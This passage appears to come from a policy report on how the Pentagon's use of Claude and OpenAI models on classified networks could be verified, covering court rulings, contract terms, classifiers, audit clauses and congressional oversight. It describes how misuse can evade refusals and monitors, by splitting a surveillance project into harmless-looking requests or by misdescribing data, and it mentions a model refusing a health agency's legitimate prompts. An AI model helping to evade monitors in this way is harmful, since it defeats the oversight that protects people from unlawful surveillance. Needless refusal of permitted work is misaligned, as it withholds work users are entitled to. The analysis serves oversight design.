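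The majority also excused the Pentagon from looking closely at how it used Claude. Hegseth had preferred "a clean break" to the delay and expense of what the court called "a granular inquiry into every possible use" by the main contractors. The court may be right that such an inquiry would have been slow, but Congress or an inspector would want an inventory of uses. Under the ruling, the Pentagon could remove a model it considered dangerous without first establishing what the model was doing.

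The rulings are compatible on some points. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in section 3252. But the courts disagreed about why the Pentagon acted. Lin found that it had retaliated for public speech, while the majority found that it had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term it considered essential. Lin's explanation better fits the president's and Hegseth's posts, which attacked the company's politics at length. Hegseth's February 24 threat to impose the designation unless Anthropic accepted all lawful uses fits the majority's explanation better. The Pentagon could have had both motives.

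Henderson dissented. According to Bot Mutiny, she thought that "manipulate" should be read in light of the words around it, such as "sabotage", and so should cover only intentionally subversive and deceptive acts. The law would then not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its restrictions. Krumins and Ligon write in their case summary that she thought Anthropic did meet the definition of a supply-chain risk. This is almost certainly an error, perhaps a missing "not", because it contradicts the quoted passages and would make her dissent very hard to understand.

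Henderson also warned that the next supplier would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, even though Congress's own discussion of the law described different threats. The majority's reading does fit the broad phrase "any person", but a definition that ignores motive could cover nearly every software company, because almost all of them decide what their products will and won't do.

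On October 13 Anthropic asked for a rehearing, either by the same three judges or by the full court (en banc). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's claim that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Anthropic also argues in the petition that the decision conflicts with Lin's. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* summarizes the practical complaint that US companies could be punished for refusing Pentagon demands.

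The court had not decided whether to rehear the case by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it probably would. Morse cited three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had sided with the executive branch. Three cases are limited evidence for a forecast, especially since full-court rehearings are rare. A rehearing would also not change the technical facts much, because the dispute is now about what the law permits, no longer about whether Anthropic can access the network.

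### The Maduro raid

The capture of Nicolás Maduro on January 3, 2026, is the best available test of what Anthropic could see, because Claude was reportedly used in the operation and the company wanted to know more. According to press reports that Anthropic submitted to the D.C. Circuit, the company raised concerns with Palantir about its technology's role in the raid.

Michael's account is more hostile and less specific. In his March 17 declaration, he said that an Anthropic executive, whom he did not name, had spoken to a company that supplies the Pentagon with operational software and questioned whether it was proper to use Claude in an operation. He wrote that the episode raised "material doubts as to whether they would cause their software to stop working".

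Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding. Two days before the war with Iran, Amodei had said publicly that the company had "never raised objections to particular military operations". He had also told the Pentagon, before it acted against the company, that Anthropic did not object to this use. The government did not dispute that he said so.

The district court found that the record did not show whether the executive had been worried about the legality of the raid, its morality, or Claude's ability to do the work reliably. Michael did not identify any step Anthropic took to stop the use of Claude. The appeals court, by contrast, wrote that a dispute had arisen over whether the contract barred using Claude in an ongoing overseas operation.

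That description is hard to reconcile with the government's own evidence. Michael wrote in his memorandum that the terms of service "clearly permitted" the use, and Amodei said that the company had no objection. By March, neither side was arguing that the raid had broken the policy. The two sides may have disagreed in January and later come to agree, or the executive may have asked an ordinary question that sounded like an accusation by the time it reached the Pentagon. A transcript or a note of the conversation with Palantir would probably show which happened, but neither court quotes one in its account.

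The Anthropic executive's decision to ask Palantir matters for verification, because a company that could read military prompts might have searched them for "Caracas" instead. The decision fits the court record well, but it isn't conclusive, since a few employees with security clearances could have known things they were not allowed to tell an executive.

NBC News, however, cited unnamed sources who said that Anthropic had "high visibility" into the use of its model. That can't be literally true of prompts on classified networks, because the district court found that Anthropic is unable to view them. But the court said that Anthropic lacks *direct* visibility, which leaves open the possibility that it learned a good deal indirectly. Palantir might have given it regular summaries, or Pentagon officials might have described the kinds of work that Claude did, such as summarizing intelligence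 reports. The sources could also have meant unclassified systems, where secrecy would be less of an obstacle.

Anthropic most likely knew the general categories of use but not the individual requests. Someone with that knowledge could honestly speak of high visibility without knowing what Claude did on the night of January 3. This would also explain why Amodei could describe Claude's military applications in a public statement but did not know what part the model had played in the Minab strike.

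Several kinds of evidence could confirm or refute this. Palantir's agreement with Anthropic would show whether Palantir had to report to Anthropic on use, and in how much detail. Access lists for the classified systems would show whether any Anthropic employee could open the logs. NBC's sources could say which networks they meant and where their information came from.

Until then, the court record deserves more weight than the anonymous claim, because it rests on a named witness whose account the opposing side could challenge. Anthropic did have an interest in showing that it had no access, since it was accused of planning sabotage. But the anonymous sources, if they were close to the company, also had an interest in claiming high visibility, which would reassure anyone who feared that the military was ignoring the company's policy.

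### A policy that the developer cannot check

Anthropic has no way to send commands into the military's classified networks or get records out of them. It therefore can't control its model remotely, which clears it of the kill-switch charge, but it also can't monitor the model's use to tell whether the military follows its usage policy.

If an intelligence office asked Claude Gov to sort through the phone locations of everyone in an American city, Claude might refuse. It probably wouldn't refuse if the office split the work into small, harmless-looking requests. The monitor might give some of those requests high scores, but Anthropic would never see them. Palantir's engineers might notice the pattern but might not be allowed to discuss it. Anthropic could easily first hear of the project from a journalist, or never hear of it.

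The public can therefore learn little from Amodei's assurance that the Minab use case did not violate company policy. The policy he was applying allows a wide range of military work. By January 2026, the version for Pentagon partners permitted offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and certain kinds of intelligence collection. Most military uses of Claude probably fell within those terms, but Anthropic cannot confirm it.

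A developer can still ask questions, as the executive did after the Maduro raid, but doing so has become riskier. Michael's memorandum listed the question among the reasons for treating Anthropic as a threat, and the D.C. Circuit counted the resulting uncertainty in the Pentagon's favor. Lin took the opposite view, writing that a vendor does not become a potential adversary "whenever it asks probing questions". As long as both rulings stand, the Pentagon can still exclude a supplier under the broader law. Hegseth had told Anthropic in February that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns, and the companies that replaced Anthropic have good reason not to raise them.

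The military could give a developer some visibility without giving it any control. For example, it could release a monthly count of high-risk scores after checking that the numbers revealed nothing secret. Claude Gov's monitor already produced the raw data. The count would not show what anyone had asked, and it would be only as reliable as the scoring, but the developer would at least know to ask for an explanation if the count rose sharply.

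Anthropic could not set up this kind of reporting by itself. Section 4713 defines supply-chain risk to include extracting data from a product or surveilling its use, and on the majority's reading a good motive is no defense. A monitor that secretly reported to Anthropic would arguably fit that definition better than a trained refusal does. Reporting that the Pentagon had approved in advance would be much harder to treat as a supply-chain risk, so a developer that wants to see how the military uses its model will need a contract that grants that access.

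## Contract terms and company staff as checks on use

A developer that can't see into a classified network can still influence how its models are used there by writing limits into a contract and by sending employees with security clearances to work beside the military's users. Anthropic relied mainly on its contracts. OpenAI says it has contract terms, cleared staff and safety software that it runs itself.

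### How a usage policy reaches a military user

An ordinary customer accepts Anthropic's usage policy when opening an account. On classified networks, the policy had to pass through several agreements. Anthropic supplied Claude to a platform company such as Palantir, which accepted the policy and sold its own software to the Pentagon under a separate contract. That contract had to repeat the restrictions, and commanders then had to turn them into instructions for their staff. An intelligence officer typing a request had signed nothing with Anthropic. If one of these agreements omitted or loosened a restriction, Anthropic might have a claim against the platform company but none against the Pentagon.

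Tillipman (2026) warns in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that when a model reaches the military through an integrator, the integrator's separate deal with the developer may govern its use instead of the developer's own agreement with the government, with different rights and remedies. Emil Michael's March memo referred to the terms of service in the prime contractor's contract, which suggests that the restrictions on Claude did reach the Pentagon.

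The policy also varies by customer. Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy*, as it stood in 2025, said the company might adjust its rules for selected government bodies, for example to allow foreign intelligence analysis. Before agreeing, Anthropic would consider the model's suitability for the task, the safeguards against misuse and mistakes, the agency's legal powers, its willingness to keep talking to Anthropic, and how much independent and democratic oversight the agency was under. Anthropic was therefore relying on others to monitor the customer, since it could not do so itself. The page still listed weapons design and malicious cyber operations as forbidden. By January 2026, the version for Pentagon partners allowed offensive cyber operations, so a reader of the public page could not have known which rules applied to the military.

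An archived version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* states that the company may slow, suspend or end a customer's access "if we learn that you have violated" the policy. On a classified network, Anthropic can't slow or suspend access, and it will learn of a violation only if somebody reports it.

A breach has no consequences unless someone reports it, and the people best placed to notice one have little reason to speak up. The users may not know the terms exist, and Palantir earns its money from the Pentagon. Trope explains in *When Deft Hands Are Needed* that contracting officers file at least one performance report a year on each contractor, and that officials consult these reports when they award new work. An integrator that accuses its customer of a breach could therefore get a worse report and lose future contracts.

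### Anthropic's two restrictions and the any-lawful-use clause

In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The Pentagon told the company to drop its restrictions and let the department, its contractors and subcontractors use Claude for all lawful purposes. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

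Amodei gave different reasons for the two bans. He argued that the law on surveillance had fallen behind the technology. The government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and a capable model could combine them into a full picture of anyone's life. The surveillance ban therefore covered some uses that are probably legal, and accepting "any lawful use" would have meant allowing them. On weapons, he wrote that fully autonomous systems might one day prove critical to national defense, but that today's models were too unreliable to run them. He offered the Pentagon joint research to improve the models' reliability, but it did not accept.

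In his AI strategy memo of January 9, 2026, Hegseth extended the Pentagon's demand to every contract for AI services, ordering officials to add "any lawful use" language within 180 days, by July 8. He also told the department to use models without "usage policy constraints" on lawful military work. Tillipman reads that instruction as covering technical safeguards as well as contract terms, since a model trained to refuse a lawful request limits the military just as a written ban does. The General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, has proposed a similar clause for its own contracts.

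Under Anthropic's policy, a verifier would mostly have had to establish facts, such as whether anyone had used Claude for mass surveillance of Americans. With the new any-lawful-use clause, the verifier would also have to decide whether a use was legal. Tillipman points out that the government is the first and often the only interpreter of the law at the moment of use.

Exceptions also caused trouble. Anthropic's public page describes changes that the company and an agency negotiate in advance, but Michael said an exception to one of the bans would have required a real-time call. His is the only public account of that conversation.

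### The checks that OpenAI describes

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified networks on the evening the talks with Anthropic collapsed. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which the company published the next day, names three forbidden uses: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. OpenAI said that other developers relied mainly on usage policies and that its own approach was stronger because it also controlled how the model ran.

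One check is where the model runs. OpenAI said it would supply its models only through the cloud and would not install them on "edge" devices, which are computers in the field, such as those aboard drones. It argued that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. That is true of a drone that has to choose targets after losing its radio link. But a model in a data center could still choose aim points for missiles that don't need to contact it after launch, and a program could send those choices on without human review. The cloud-only restriction therefore rules out one important kind of autonomous weapon, but the contract has to address the others.

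The main technical check is what OpenAI calls its safety stack. It includes classifiers, programs that check whether a request or reply belongs to a forbidden category. OpenAI said it would run and update the classifiers itself, keep full discretion over them, and be able to use them to "independently verify" that nobody crossed its red lines. If the system works that way, it is a large improvement on Claude Gov's monitor, whose scores Anthropic could not read. But OpenAI didn't explain in its statement who sees alerts, whether a classifier can block a request or only flag it, or whether any information about alerts leaves the classified network.

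OpenAI also promised that cleared engineers would help the government and that cleared safety researchers would be "in the loop". The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes a February 27 contract amendment covering the engineers, who help government employees install and use the system. The military can send the engineers to combatant commands and other "warfighting support settings".

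An engineer at Central Command's headquarters would learn far more about how officers use a model than Anthropic could from California. But the engineer's job is to help those officers get results, and need-to-know rules may confine the engineer to a few projects. An engineer who saw a forbidden use could not describe it to an uncleared executive. The safety researchers might be better placed to look for violations, but being "in the loop" could mean anything from reading flagged requests every morning to joining a call once a month.

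### What the published contract language covers

OpenAI published part of its contract, which lets the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes". The text forbids using the system to direct autonomous weapons on its own wherever law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. If Pentagon policy stopped requiring human control in some situation, the clause, as written, would no longer forbid that use.

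OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today, so later changes would not loosen it. The published extract supports this only in part. Its sentence about testing cites a Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons by date, January 25, 2023, but its sentence about human control gives no date. Another clause may fix all the rules in their current form, but Tillipman notes that nobody can judge how this would work without the full agreement.

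Within days, after a public backlash, OpenAI and the Pentagon agreed to new surveillance terms. Under these terms, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans, including through commercially purchased personal data. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement before using OpenAI's services. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the parties had not yet signed the new terms.

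The amendment closed the gap that had most worried Amodei by naming purchased data. Tillipman's concern is the word "intentionally". An analyst might ask the model to map a foreign smuggling network and receive, along with the foreign suspects, profiles of 400 Americans who had called them. The analyst didn't set out to watch those Americans, so the Pentagon could argue that no one had broken the clause. Tillipman suggests either defining surveillance to include foreseeable by-products or adopting a procedure that treats them as events requiring control.

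### "Safety theater"

Amodei attacked OpenAI's arrangement in a memo to his staff that soon leaked. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"*, he estimated that such safeguards were "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater" in military settings. He wrote that a model lacks information about whether a person will review its output, whether the data it is given concerns Americans or foreigners, and whether the data's owners consented to its use. A user can get around many refusals by misdescribing the data.

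Amodei was writing about a competitor, within hours of losing a major customer, and nobody could measure his percentages. His technical argument still holds for single requests, because a classifier receives the same text as the model and lacks the same facts. A classifier could do better by looking across many requests, since 50,000 similar questions about people with American addresses would look suspicious even if each one looked innocent. Cleared staff could supply other missing facts, such as which project the questions came from. OpenAI's checks are therefore more convincing together than separately, provided the staff can see what the classifiers flag.

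Amodei also disclosed that Palantir had offered both companies a classifier that would supposedly block certain applications. He dismissed it as a product for placating unhappy employees. The Decoder cites a person familiar with OpenAI's plans who said the company was not working with Palantir on Defense Department projects. That had apparently changed by September, when Michael listed ChatGPT among the models available in Maven. OpenAI's February statement doesn't mention an integrator, and no public evidence shows whether its classifiers and researchers cover requests that come through Palantir's software.

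The replies were mostly about conduct. *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff 'gullible'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was "bad for society" when companies abandon democratic norms because they dislike who is in power. Amodei apologized for the memo's tone and said it did not reflect his considered views. OpenAI had already given its best substantive answer in its February statement, where it argued that a usage policy without technical controls offers even less protection. That is a fair criticism of Anthropic's arrangement, which had no means of detecting a violation.

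OpenAI's statement had described the safeguards as part of a finished agreement, but Connie LaRossa, who leads the company's US national security policy, said on March 4 that their terms were "still being negotiated". The Decoder adds that the parties had set aside three months to settle the technical mechanisms and deployment scenarios. The statement is therefore better evidence of what OpenAI wanted than of what the Pentagon eventually installed.

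### Google, xAI and the other suppliers

xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms first. Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026) reported in late February that Elon Musk's company had recently agreed to "all lawful purposes", and that the Pentagon insisted on the same standard for OpenAI and Google. Altman told his staff that at least one competitor, presumably xAI, would tell the government "We'll do whatever you want", according to Tillipman. This was a rival's prediction, but it identifies a real problem for any developer that wants stricter terms.

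On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies for its classified networks. DW lists them as OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, SpaceX (which by then owned xAI) and the startup Reflection. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the deals covered Impact Levels 6 and 7. Level 7 does not appear in the Pentagon's published scale and presumably means systems above Secret.

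The public knows little about the terms. Toh and Mullins write that the deals made after the break with Anthropic appear to give the Pentagon more control over how it uses the models. Emirates 24/7's *Pentagon inks AI deals with Google, Microsoft, AWS, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX* reports that an unnamed company said its agreement required human oversight in certain situations. The company could be OpenAI, repeating what it had already published, or another company with a similar clause.

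Nvidia and Reflection make open models. A license can still restrict what a customer does with such a model, but the developer has no service to withdraw and usually no staff on site.

| Developer | Limits on use | Checks the developer could carry out | Contract papers released by September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, before the dispute | The law, plus bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare | None on classified networks | 2025 prototype agreement |
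| OpenAI | All lawful purposes, with limits tied largely to existing law | Classifiers and cleared staff, by its own account | 2025 agreement and later amendments, with the oversight section blacked out |
| Google | Probably all lawful purposes | None described in the released papers | 2025 agreement; classified-network terms still to come |
| xAI | All lawful purposes | None described in the released papers | 2025 agreement; classified-network terms still to come |

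### What the records lawsuit released

The contract papers became public because The Intercept, working with Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued under the US Freedom of Information Act. It obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. They cover the July 2025 agreements with all four developers and some later amendments.

Under the 2025 agreements, the companies may receive test datasets for military tasks, briefings on operational missions, and the Pentagon's plans for adopting AI. In return, they brief the Pentagon on their models' performance, forecast the risks of future models, and join simulated exercises. None of this information covers how officers have used a company's model. But the agreements show that the Pentagon is willing to share sensitive material with developers when it sees a benefit, so secrecy alone doesn't explain the lack of reports on use.

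Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, objected to the risk forecasts. She told The Intercept that a company reporting on the dangers of its own product has a conflict of interest, and that independent assessment would serve the public better. Her objection applies equally to company staff who check military use, because their employer would lose revenue if the staff found a serious violation.

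The government completely redacted the "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's February 27 amendment, which is the most interesting part for verification. The section might give OpenAI's researchers access to logs, or it might give the Pentagon the final say over the classifiers. The released documents for Google and xAI contain no such section, but this is weak evidence that those companies lack oversight rights, since the government had not yet released their agreements for classified networks.

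A second dispute concerns a clause asking OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates". Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, found the clause in a contract version numbered P00003. The Intercept had asked only for final, signed contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked "draft". A separate document, signed by both sides on February 6, indicates that OpenAI accepted an expanded P00003 that day. When The Intercept asked whether the clause was in the final agreement, the Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon said the document was the signed and executed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told The Intercept to disregard that answer because the Pentagon needed more time to investigate.

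OpenAI says the Pentagon proposed the language, the company rejected it, and the signed contract doesn't include it. A Pentagon official, Trevor Tiedeman, suggested that "wires crossing" might explain the discrepancy. This is plausible, since offices do send out the wrong version of a file, and OpenAI's denial is specific enough that the real contract could easily disprove it if it were false. The February 6 signature doesn't settle the matter, because the text OpenAI accepted may differ from the text the government released. Publishing the executed P00003 with its signature page would resolve the question.

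Even as a draft, the clause shows what the Pentagon wanted, and it matches Hegseth's January memo. A low refusal rate can be harmless, because some refusals are mistakes. The commercial version of Claude once refused legitimate prompts from a public health agency, and an analyst needs a model that will discuss explosives. But a single percentage does not distinguish mistaken refusals from justified ones, so a supplier could meet the target by removing both.

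The episode also shows how hard it is to check a contract from outside. The government's own lawyer gave an answer about which text was in force, then withdrew it. A verifier would have to establish what the contract's terms are before checking whether the military obeys them.

### After a breach

If someone discovers a violation and tells the developer, the developer's options depend on the type of contract. Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) explains that agencies most often buy AI as ordinary commercial software, on commercial terms. Many other military contracts follow standard federal rules. Trope writes that these rules usually require a contractor to keep working while a dispute is pending. A company that stopped in protest could therefore breach its contract. Tillipman adds that the usual remedy is money, which may arrive months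 or years after the event.

Anthropic's 2025 deal was an Other Transaction agreement, which is exempt from most federal procurement rules and lets the parties choose their own dispute procedure, or none. OpenAI did not say what type of contract it had signed for classified work. The released papers suggest that it amended its 2025 prototype agreement, which would probably make this an Other Transaction agreement too. OpenAI may therefore have negotiated unusually strong or very weak remedies.

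Money is a poor remedy for this kind of breach. If an agency used a model to watch Americans unlawfully, the developer might suffer no loss that a court could measure in money. The harm would fall on the people under surveillance, who are not parties to the contract.

OpenAI says it could end the agreement if the Pentagon violated it, but by then the forbidden use would already have happened, and the Pentagon might keep using the model anyway. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that the administration would have used "government powers" to keep Claude if Anthropic had told the military to stop using it before a replacement was ready. OpenAI may have more practical leverage because it says it runs part of the system, including classifiers that can block requests. But Tillipman notes that it is unclear whether the safety clause or the any-lawful-use clause prevails if a classifier blocks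 a lawful request. Altman told employees that they "do not get to make operational decisions" and hoped the government would tolerate the safeguards in order to get good models. That suggests the classifiers depend partly on the Pentagon's willingness to accept them.

### What an audit clause would contain

None of the published terms gives a developer a clear right to check how the military uses its model. An effective clause would have to cover what records are kept, who reads them, what the integrator must do and what happens after a violation.

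The contract clause would have to require the military or the integrator to keep the text of requests and replies, the model version, its standing instructions and any classifier scores for a minimum period. Ninety days would be too short, because requests from the day of the Minab strike would have been deleted by the end of May, and senators were still asking for the investigation's findings in July. The records would also help the Pentagon monitor how well the systems perform. The Brennan Center questions whether the department can get the data it needs to do this when companies own the systems.

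Someone with the right clearance would then need permission to read the records. The contract should name this review as an official purpose, because a clearance does not give access to files without a need to know. The reviewer could be a developer's employee, who understands the model, or an independent auditor, who has less to lose if a violation is found. The contract should also specify what the reviewer may tell uncleared executives. A short list of permitted answers might be enough: no violation found, a violation of a named restriction, or records too incomplete to tell.

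An auditor could not read every request. If one request in 1,000 broke the rules, a random sample of 3,000 would include at least one violation about 95% of the time. If only one in 100,000 did, the same sample would include a violation about 3% of the time. The auditor would therefore need to search high-scoring requests and unusually busy accounts as well as sampling at random. An analyst might also spread a forbidden project over many innocent-looking prompts, so the auditor should be able to ask what a project was for.

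The integrator's duties matter most when the developer has no contract with the military unit. Palantir, for example, would have to include the developer's restrictions in its own contract with the Pentagon, preserve the logs, and report a suspected violation within a fixed number of days. The Pentagon would have to agree to this, because Palantir can't release classified records on its own authority. These duties should also cover changes of model, since users can switch a tool from one developer's model to another's.

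A violation needs a consequence short of ending the contract. The Pentagon might have to explain the incident in writing, correct the practice, and suspend the tool involved if the violation continued. Missing records should also count as a violation, because otherwise an office could avoid scrutiny by deleting its logs.

### A right to know and a right to stop

The Pentagon's main objection to these checks is that elected leaders and their appointees should control military operations. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over those operations, and Michael said that one private company could not set the rules for the US military. They have a good point about vetoes, since voters can't remove a company's chief executive.

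A right to know would not give a company that power, because an auditor who reads records a month later cannot delay a strike. The same approach could have solved the dispute over exceptions. A commander facing an emergency could have acted at once, without calling Anthropic for permission, and recorded the exception for a cleared reviewer to examine within, say, 72 hours. The any-lawful-use clause does not rule this out, because it governs what the military may do with a model and does not address what the military must disclose.

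The Pentagon could object that sharing information invites pressure. Google's employees learned enough about Project Maven to protest, and the company then declined to seek further work on it. A developer that received a troubling audit could leak it or refuse to supply its next model. A contract can reduce this risk. It could keep the auditor's report confidential and free of operational details, and commit the developer to supplying the model for a fixed period whatever the audit found. Anthropic offered something similar in March. Nolan reports that Amodei pledged to continue supplying the Pentagon at nominal cost for as long as necessary.

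Competition between developers is a harder obstacle to audit rights. A separate article in Lawfare argues that Anthropic's stance could not constrain the government, because the government would get unrestricted AI from someone else. A developer that asks for audit rights faces the same problem if its rivals ask for nothing. The Pentagon could require audit rights in all its AI contracts, and the Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* makes a general case for turning legal aims into contract requirements. But the Pentagon could also drop that requirement later. The Lawfare article concludes that only legislation would survive a change of supplier or president.

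## Inspectors, legislators and auditors inside the same country

Several American bodies already have legal access to secret records and can use that access without an AI company's permission. But they first have to learn that there is something to request, and then they need people who can understand what they receive.

### Congress

Members of Congress can receive classified information because of their office, but their staff need clearances. Most of this information goes to a few committees. The armed services committees oversee the Pentagon, the intelligence committees oversee the spy agencies, and the appropriations committees decide how much each may spend. A committee can subpoena records, but normally only if its chair or a majority of its members agrees. The lawmakers who wrote to Hegseth about Minab had not issued a subpoena, so he had no legal duty to meet their deadline.

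Congress has more leverage when it controls money that the Pentagon wants. The defense act for fiscal 2026 withheld a quarter of Hegseth's travel budget until the Pentagon gave the armed services committees unedited video of its strikes on suspected drug boats. *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), a committee draft for fiscal 2027, has two sections that would limit travel funds for Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Congress could use a similar clause to demand Maven's records from February 28 or a list of the models on Secret networks.

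Few committee staff could interpret those records. Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, and it relies heavily on reports that the Pentagon writes about itself. AI now helps write some of them, according to *Pentagon boasts of using AI to write reports mandated by Congress* (2026). AI-assisted reports can be accurate, but lawmakers would want to know which official had checked each one against the underlying records.

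Much of what lawmakers learn also stays secret. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026) notes that the Senate Armed Services Committee and six of its seven subcommittees considered this year's defense bill in closed session. A senator who learned in a classified briefing that a model had misread an image could press for a correction, but normally couldn't tell voters why.

### Inspectors general

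The Pentagon's inspector general can look at individual cases in more detail. By law the office may read the department's records, and it can subpoena documents from contractors such as Palantir. For the Minab strike, it could ask for Maven's entries on the compound, find out which model version the analysts had used, and interview the people who reviewed the target. In January 2022 it published an evaluation of how the Pentagon managed Project Maven's contracts, but reviewing a strike would be a very different task.

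Insiders, such as a cleared OpenAI engineer who saw a forbidden use, could also lawfully take a classified complaint to the inspector general. This is probably the most realistic way for a violation to come to light, because the engineer doesn't have to persuade the Pentagon or the company to start an inquiry. It still requires someone who recognizes the violation and is willing to risk their career to report it.

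The defense secretary can stop an inspector general's inquiry that involves operational plans, intelligence or similar matters if he judges this necessary for national security. He then has to give Congress his reasons, so at least some lawmakers would learn that the inquiry existed. The president can also dismiss an inspector general. In January 2025, President Trump removed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others.

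An inspector's legal right to see records doesn't help if nobody kept them. In 2025 the Pentagon inspector general's office investigated Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's use of the messaging app Signal to discuss strikes in Yemen. Hegseth declined an interview and sent a written statement, and the investigators had to rely partly on messages that The Atlantic had published. They would have no published copy to use if the military had deleted an analyst's exchange with Claude.

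The office mainly employs auditors, evaluators and criminal investigators, so it would probably need outside help to test a language model. PolicyRisk's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, an automated bill summary, lists an extra $27 million for the office in the Senate draft but does not connect the money to AI.

### The Government Accountability Office

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programs for Congress, usually at a committee's request or because a law requires it. It has a general right to agency records and can sue an agency that refuses to provide them. The main exception is that it cannot sue for records of activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. A targeting database may or may not fall under this exception, since intelligence officers build it and operations staff use it.

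GAO may also be able to examine company records, because Other Transaction agreements worth more than $5 million, like the one Anthropic signed in 2025, normally have to allow it. Anthropic's records would contain very little about how its models are used, so GAO would learn more from Palantir's.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) has a science and technology team and more technical staff than the congressional committees, but its audits often take a year or longer. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026) examined 13 purchases at four agencies, including the Pentagon, and reported that some agency officials struggled to find data scientists and other experts to evaluate contractors' proposals. GAO recommended that each agency systematically collect lessons from its AI purchases, and all four agreed.

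The shortage of experts makes an auditor's work harder. If an agency had nobody who could question a supplier's claims when it bought a system, its files probably contain little besides those claims. Toh and Mullins argue that the government has to accept the upfront cost of building its own expertise. That expertise would help with oversight even if the Pentagon kept buying commercial models.

### Military lawyers and courts

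Military lawyers can intervene earlier than anyone else, because a lawyer who advises on a strike can ask where a target came from before anyone fires. But the lawyer works within the chain of command and may have only a few minutes, and the summary on the screen may not show that a model wrote it. Hegseth removed the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force in February 2025, which may have made others more reluctant to object. A lawyer's approval therefore helps show that a legal review took place, but it is weak evidence that anyone checked the model's work.

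Courts can order the government to produce records, and judges can read classified material in private. But courts have no technical staff and depend mostly on what each side submits. They also need a plaintiff who can show an injury, which Anthropic could do easily because the government had publicly cut off its business. A person whose phone records went through a model on a secret network would probably never find out.

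In the brief attached to their *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), the ACLU and CDT, two civil-liberties groups supporting Anthropic, argue that the means of enforcing surveillance law are weak and open to abuse. The cases they cite include *Clapper v. Amnesty International*, in which the Supreme Court turned away a challenge to a surveillance law in 2013 because the plaintiffs could not show that the government had intercepted, or was about to intercept, their communications. They also cite *Wikimedia Foundation v. NSA*, which an appeals court ended in 2021 after the government invoked the state-secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence on national security grounds.

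The families in Minab would face an additional obstacle, since American courts generally refuse to review decisions about military strikes abroad.

### Lists of AI uses

All of these bodies could work faster from a list of where the military uses AI. The Advancing American AI Act of 2022 requires federal agencies to publish a list of their AI uses every year. White House budget office guidance also requires them to include pilots and any uses they ended in the past year, according to FedScoop. But the guidance doesn't require the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies to list individual uses, and it doesn't cover AI in national security systems. Maven's work on a Secret network therefore has no public entry.

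Even civilian agencies have produced late and incomplete lists of their AI uses. The Small Business Administration published its first only in the spring of 2026, FedScoop reports, although it had used AI since at least 2021 and had an internal list of 21 uses in 2024. In an earlier review of inventories for fiscal 2022, GAO found that 15 of the 20 agencies that reported AI uses had submitted incomplete or inaccurate data. That review left out the Pentagon, which was exempt.

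The Pentagon has kept a separate inventory for its own managers and Congress. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022) found that the early version excluded classified activities and that the department had no overall plan for completing it. A companion GAO report counted at least 685 projects as of April 2021. That figure is now mainly of historical interest because it predates Claude's arrival on classified networks by more than three years. It also counts projects, so a single entry could represent a system with tens of thousands of users. GAO does not appear to have published a newer count that covers classified uses.

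An annual list would also go out of date quickly. Michael said the number of people using commercial AI through the GenAI.mil platform grew from 80,000 in December 2025 to 1.5 million in June 2026. These figures don't show what people use it for, but growth that fast makes it unlikely that any central office knows every use.

The Biden administration tried to fill part of the gap in October 2024 with a framework for AI in national security. It prohibited some uses and told agencies to make a yearly inventory of "high-impact" ones, including those with a waiver from the framework's safety rules. The inventory was for executive branch officials, so Congress could have used it only if someone shared it.

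The framework probably no longer has much force. In January 2025 Trump revoked the executive order that had led to it and told officials to review the policies made under that order. According to Small Wars Journal, a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 directed the Pentagon to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI. Neither step necessarily cancels the inventory, but the Pentagon may no longer compile it. Because the framework was never a statute, a president can replace it without a vote in Congress.

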